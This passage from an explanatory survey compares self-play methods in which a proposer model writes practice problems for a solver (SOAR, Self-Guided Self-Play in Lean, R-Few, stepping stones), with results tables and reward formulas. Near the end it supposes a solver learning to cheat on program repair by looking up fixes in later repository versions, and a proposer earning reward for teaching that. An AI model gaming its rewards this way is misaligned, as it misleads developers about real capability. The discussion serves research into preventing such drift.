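Tying a proposer to an outside goal has helped in the few experiments that tried it, and it discourages some kinds of drift that validity checks and difficulty rewards miss. In the strictest version, the proposer's reward is the solver's measured improvement on a target the proposer did not choose. For the agent that repairs programs, a developer would count how many real bugs in a collection the solver can repair, train the solver on bugs the proposer planted, and count again.

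Counting the letter e in a file would then earn the proposer nothing. The ambiguous question about boxes of apples would probably earn nothing either, because learning this proposer's conventions doesn't help with problems that other people wrote.

### Measuring the improvement

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, built a system called SOAR around this reward. The target was mathematics problems that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had failed to solve in 128 attempts at each. They found 719 such problems in the MATH benchmark and 1,428 in HARP, another collection of competition problems. They made half of each set available during training and kept the other half for a final test.

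The proposer and the solver start as two copies of the same model. Each round has an inner loop, which trains solvers, inside an outer loop, which trains the proposer:

1. The proposer writes 256 questions with answers, which the system divides into four sets of 64.
2. For each set, four copies of the solver train on it for 10 steps.
3. Every copy then attempts the same 64 hard problems. A set's reward is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the accuracy of the solver before this training.
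4. The proposer's update makes questions like those in the better sets more likely. The system normally discards the trained copies.

Suppose the solver starts out solving 1 of the 64 hard problems, and the copies trained on the four sets solve 3, 1, 1 and 0 on average. The rewards are about 0.031, 0, 0 and −0.016. SOAR subtracts the mean of the other three rewards from each reward, which gives advantages of about +0.036, −0.005, −0.005 and −0.026. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Every question in the best set gets +0.036, including any that didn't help.

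If the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, which is less than one extra problem out of 64, a trained copy from the best set becomes the new starting solver. The proposer then has to find questions that help this better solver. Runs lasted up to 200 rounds and had at most four of these promotions. The system saves the questions that led to each promotion.

The proposer never sees a hard problem and learns about the target only through its rewards, four numbers per round. In early trials, Sundaram and colleagues found that a proposer that saw example questions often just copied them.

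They tested the saved questions by training fresh copies of the original model on them together with the hard training problems. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems that the trained models solved at least once in 32 attempts. SOAR never trained on the third benchmark, OlympiadBench. Where SOAR has two figures, the first is for a proposer rewarded on MATH and the second is for one rewarded on HARP.

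| Added to the hard problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 128 questions from a proposer with a solve-rate reward | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| 128 questions from SOAR's trained proposer | 19.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 / 11.1 |
| Questions saved at SOAR's promotions | 18.9 | 12.3 | 10.6 / 12.0 |
| 128 human-written MATH questions | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| All 6,750 MATH training questions | 22.0 | 16.2 | 13.1 |

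The model solved 7.5% of the MATH problems without any training, so training on the hard problems alone barely helped. Making four times as many attempts at each problem during training raised the result only to 12.4%. SOAR's saved questions produced about three quarters of the gain from the full MATH training set. The solver was still weak, getting only 1.7% of the problems right on a single attempt, up from 0.5%.

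The solve-rate proposer had the same training, but its reward was essentially the one from Absolute Zero, averaged over each set. The second and third rows of the table are the fairest comparison because both use 128 new questions from the trained proposers.

SOAR's advantage is clearest on MATH. On OlympiadBench, the proposer rewarded on MATH did no better than the solve-rate one. Results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations on MATH of 3.7 points for SOAR's proposer and 7.5 for the solve-rate proposer. Much of the solve-rate variation comes from one of the three proposers, whose questions produced little or no progress on any benchmark. Some of the others wrote very effective questions, so the solve-rate reward seems able to produce good proposers, but not reliably.

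Repetitive questions are a likely reason. The untrained model scored 35 on a measure of how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contains, SOAR's proposers scored 32 and 35, and the solve-rate proposers scored 11. The solve-rate proposers' questions became steadily less varied as their reward rose.

### Wrong answers and high costs

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that well-posed questions mattered more than correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they used as a judge, rated about 65% of the questions saved at promotions as well-posed but only 33% as having a correct answer. The solve-rate proposers wrote correct answers far more often (55%), yet their questions helped less.

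This is good evidence that correct answers weren't decisive. It's weaker evidence about well-posedness, because the solve-rate proposers' questions were about as well-posed as SOAR's saved ones (64%). Variety better explains the difference between the two. A direct test would train solvers on the same questions with corrected answers, and then on a version without the ambiguous questions.

A solver can learn from questions whose answers are mostly wrong, possibly because a wrong answer often does little harm. If none of the solver's attempts gives that answer, they all earn about the same reward and the question has almost no effect. The questions with right answers can still teach the solver something. A set of questions whose wrong answers did serious damage would also lower accuracy on the hard problems, and the proposer would learn to avoid it.

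The main drawback of SOAR is how much compute it needs. Each round takes 16 short training runs, or up to 3,200 over 200 rounds. A full run took 32 high-end GPUs 48 to 60 hours and saved at most 256 questions, or at least 6 GPU-hours per question. The experiments also used only one 3B model, so they don't show how well the method scales.

### Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, link proposals to the target in a way that takes less computation. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, shows the proposer a theorem that the solver hasn't proved yet and prompts it to write a simpler one that would be useful for proving the first. A third model, the Guide, then scores the result, and the system doesn't measure whether the proposal helped.

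The target was a set of 3,323 theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every proof. The proposer, the solver and the Guide all started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B but had separate weights. The Guide received a little extra training to follow the output format and then stayed frozen.

In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every theorem in the set and at every proposal. The proposer's reward is the product of two scores. The difficulty score is $1-s$, or zero if the solver never proves the proposal or if the proposal is among the easiest 30%. The Guide's score is

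$$R_{\text{guide}} = \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})$$

Relevance to the unsolved theorem ranges from 0 to 5, and complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the proposal has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is 0.

Suppose the proposer writes a simple lemma that would directly help prove the unsolved theorem, and the solver proves it in two of eight attempts. The lemma's difficulty score is 0.75. With a relevance of 4, the Guide's score is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A long, complicated theorem that the solver proves in one of eight attempts has a higher difficulty score, 0.875, but its reward is zero because it is too complex. Without the Guide, the proposer would get a larger reward for the complicated theorem than for the lemma.

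The Guide's scoring is stricter about clarity than relevance. A simple theorem unrelated to the target still scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, half the maximum, while an extremely relevant theorem that is too complex scores 0.

Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems that the solver had proved at least once, and estimated from it that progress would stop at 67.1% for the full system, 7% higher than for the best ordinary reinforcement learning they tried. After 6.3 million attempts, the 7B solver had proved more of the theorems than a 671B version of the same model did with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model because it had by then made nearly 1,900 attempts per theorem, counting its attempts at the proposals.

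### Which part of the system did most?

Without the Guide, the proposals drifted severely. Over 80% of them eventually had "either-or" conclusions, which state that at least one of several claims is true, compared with under 10% in the original set. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the original length. The solver could prove more of these proposals, so it had more to train on, but it proved fewer of the target theorems.

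A plausible reason is that extra alternatives make a theorem harder to prove without making it impossible. To prove "A or B or C", the solver needs to prove only one of the three, but it has to work out which. A proposer that is rewarded most when the solve rate is low but above zero can therefore reach such a rate by adding alternatives.

The drift happened even though the proposer and solver had separate weights and rewards, and a sound program checked every proof. None of these measures prevents proposals that are valid and difficult but useless.

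Two other versions of the system also lacked the Guide:

| Version | Proposer sees an unsolved theorem | Proposer trains | Guide | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Better than ordinary training, worse than the two above |
| No link to the target | No | Yes | No | No better than ordinary training |

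Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem helped most. The second and fourth versions both trained the proposer without a Guide, but only the one that showed it an unsolved theorem improved on ordinary training. A frozen proposer that was shown unsolved theorems also beat ordinary training, until the solver could prove most of what the proposer could write. Training the proposer therefore helped with the target theorems only when it had a target to work towards.

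The version without the link also used a different prompt, which asked for a theorem from a random area of mathematics, so its failure may come partly from writing about the wrong topics. Showing the proposer theorems that the solver had already proved would test whether the theorem needs to be unsolved or only needs to come from the right set.

The Guide raised the ceiling by only 1.6 percentage points. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied by 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The 1.1% reflects only the curve fitting, so whole training runs could vary more. Two results favour the Guide. The full system was ahead throughout training, and the worst drift began only after about 4 million attempts, so the Guide might matter more in longer runs.

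The Guide is also partly the researchers' work. During a long trial run, they read the proposals, looked for flaws and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise them. The final instructions include a specific penalty for either-or conclusions. The experiment therefore shows that a frozen 7B model can enforce a rule against a kind of drift that people have already noticed, but not that it would notice a new kind by itself.

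### Cheaper anchors

The R-Few system of Yu and colleagues uses a pool of human-written questions as its link to the outside. The proposer receives zero to five of them each time it writes a question. The pool contains roughly 2,300 or 11,600 questions, which is 1% or 5% of a dataset of 232,000 examples. The proposer's reward has the same form as in R-Zero and doesn't depend on whether its questions resemble the human ones or help with any target.

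Qwen3-8B averaged 56.7 on nine benchmarks with the larger pool and 55.1 with the smaller one, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on the whole dataset. But the solver also trains directly on the human questions and gives them extra weight. No experiment removes them from only the solver's training or only the proposer's prompt, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from better proposals.

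R-Few also worked fairly well with an untrained proposer. That version averaged 68.0 on the five mathematics benchmarks, about the same as R-Zero with a trained proposer (67.6), while the full system averaged 71.0. Human examples seem able to replace much of the benefit of training the proposer.

Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, do without both human examples and proposer training. A frozen model writes 2,000 questions per round and then suggests changes to them. The system always accepts a change that raises the question's score $r$, which is highest when the solver's answers are moderately divided. It accepts other changes with probability

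$$\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}}{\beta}\right)$$

where a smaller $\beta$ makes it less willing to accept a lower score. This moves the questions towards those that a trained proposer would write, at less than half of R-Zero's running time.

The method averaged 53.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, compared with 52.9 for R-Zero. That lead is tiny, since one more correct answer on a 30-question competition would account for most of it. Comparing the method with a simpler version of itself may be more useful. Training the solver on the frozen model's unchanged questions raised its average from 44.1 to 51.8. Across the three models that Deng and colleagues tested, this simpler version achieved between half and five sixths of the full method's improvement.

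Freezing the proposer's weights prevents it from learning bad habits over many rounds. But this method has no outside goal. It still selects for questions that divide the solver's answers, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous questions do this too. The Lean experiments with a frozen proposer also show that a solver can run out of things to learn from it.

### Scoring a step by whether it helps

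*Asking the Right Questions* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach closest to milestones within a task. Given a hard mathematics problem, one model writes an easier related problem, called a stepping stone. A solver answers the stepping stone, then attempts the original problem with the stepping stone and its answer in its context. Each stepping stone's score is the solver's success rate on the original problem.

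This score corresponds to the earlier $q(m)$, the chance of completing the task after setting milestone $m$. As in *HIPIF*, reaching the milestone earns no reward by itself. For the program-repair agent, a developer could have it pursue "reproduce the crash" in 20 attempts and "list the files" in another 20, then train it to prefer whichever milestone led to more repairs. This takes far less compute than SOAR because the solver doesn't have to train before each measurement.

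Hu and colleagues generated 20 stepping stones for each of 160 competition problems. The best one for each problem raised the success rate by 13% on average. They chose it using half of the attempts and measured it on the other half, so the gain isn't just the result of a lucky selection. The best of 20 random competition questions brought no improvement. The best stepping stones also helped solvers of different strengths, which suggests that the benefit wasn't specific to one solver.

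But many stepping stones made the solver worse, either because they were misleading or because the solver got them wrong. Picking the best one also requires knowing the answer to the original problem. On the hardest set of problems, an average stepping stone raised success from 69.8% to 72.8%, slightly below the 73.2% reached when the solver revised its own solution.

Training on the scores improved the average stepping stone. The solver's success rate rose by 0.6% when an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the stepping stones, and by 3.1% when the trained version did. The training examples came from a stronger model, so part of the improvement could come from imitating it. A control model trained on randomly assigned scores did noticeably worse on two of the three sets but equally well on the hardest one.

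### Can the outside goal go wrong?

A proposer could overfit the outside goal. SOAR's results are some evidence against this, because the solvers improved on held-out problems and on a benchmark that was not used to calculate the rewards. The proposer also received at most 800 rewards over a full run, so it could learn little about individual problems from them.

But held-out problems don't help if they share a flaw with the ones used for the reward. Suppose the solver learns from a proposer's planted bugs to look up fixes in later versions of a repository. If the real bugs have the same loophole, the solver's score will rise on both the bugs used for the reward and the held-out ones, and the proposer will earn reward for teaching it to cheat. A developer would need to check some repairs in a different way to notice.

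Bailey and colleagues report progress on the same Lean theorems that the solver trains on, so their results don't test overfitting or show how much the solver improved on new theorems. This doesn't matter if the aim is to prove the training theorems, since a checked proof is valid however the solver found it.

This approach also requires an outside goal on which someone can check success. SOAR met this modest requirement by using 359 hard MATH problems with known answers. However, as the table shows, 128 ordinary human-written MATH questions worked better than SOAR's questions on two of the three benchmarks and about as well on the third. Where suitable practice questions already exist, it's simpler to use them.

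The case for SOAR is stronger for agents because their training tasks are expensive. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain report, 128 human-written tasks would cost $25,600 to $256,000. However, SOAR capped each attempt at 1,024 tokens, while an agent may write a million tokens on a long task. Thousands of training runs with attempts of that length could easily cost more than the human-written tasks.

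The solver must also have some chance of reaching the goal. If none of its copies solves any of the 64 hard problems, every set earns zero and the proposer learns nothing, which is the difficulty that milestones were meant to fix. SOAR avoided this because, as Sundaram and colleagues explain, the model still had a small chance of solving each problem after 128 failures, and fresh attempts did solve some of them.

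Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, consider what a proposer could aim for without a list of targets. They treat theorems as a network in which two theorems are linked if they are similarly difficult for every prover under consideration. If every finite group of theorems has enough links to theorems outside it, a proposer that moves at random between linked theorems makes the number of theorems the solver can prove grow exponentially over time.

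However, the number of theorems is a poor goal by itself, because a solver can prove endless variations on the same arithmetic. Chen and Li propose counting the theorems within a few links of what the solver can already prove. A solver that can prove six theorems in one cluster would score lower than one that can prove three in each of two clusters. This would discourage repetition, but it still wouldn't direct the proposer to the areas of mathematics people care about.

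A frozen judge such as the Guide has a different weakness. It may reject useful steps that look wrong. The Guide gives no credit to a theorem with several unrelated alternatives, although mathematicians sometimes need to split a proof into such cases. SOAR's results point to the same risk, since two thirds of its saved questions had no correct answer and a strict judge would have rejected them.

Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems. They suggest training it on the solver's results, for example by labelling a proposal as useful if the solver soon proves the theorem it was meant to help with. That would take much less compute than SOAR's separate training runs, but the labels would be less reliable. The solver trains on many proposals in each round, so a different one might have led to the proof.
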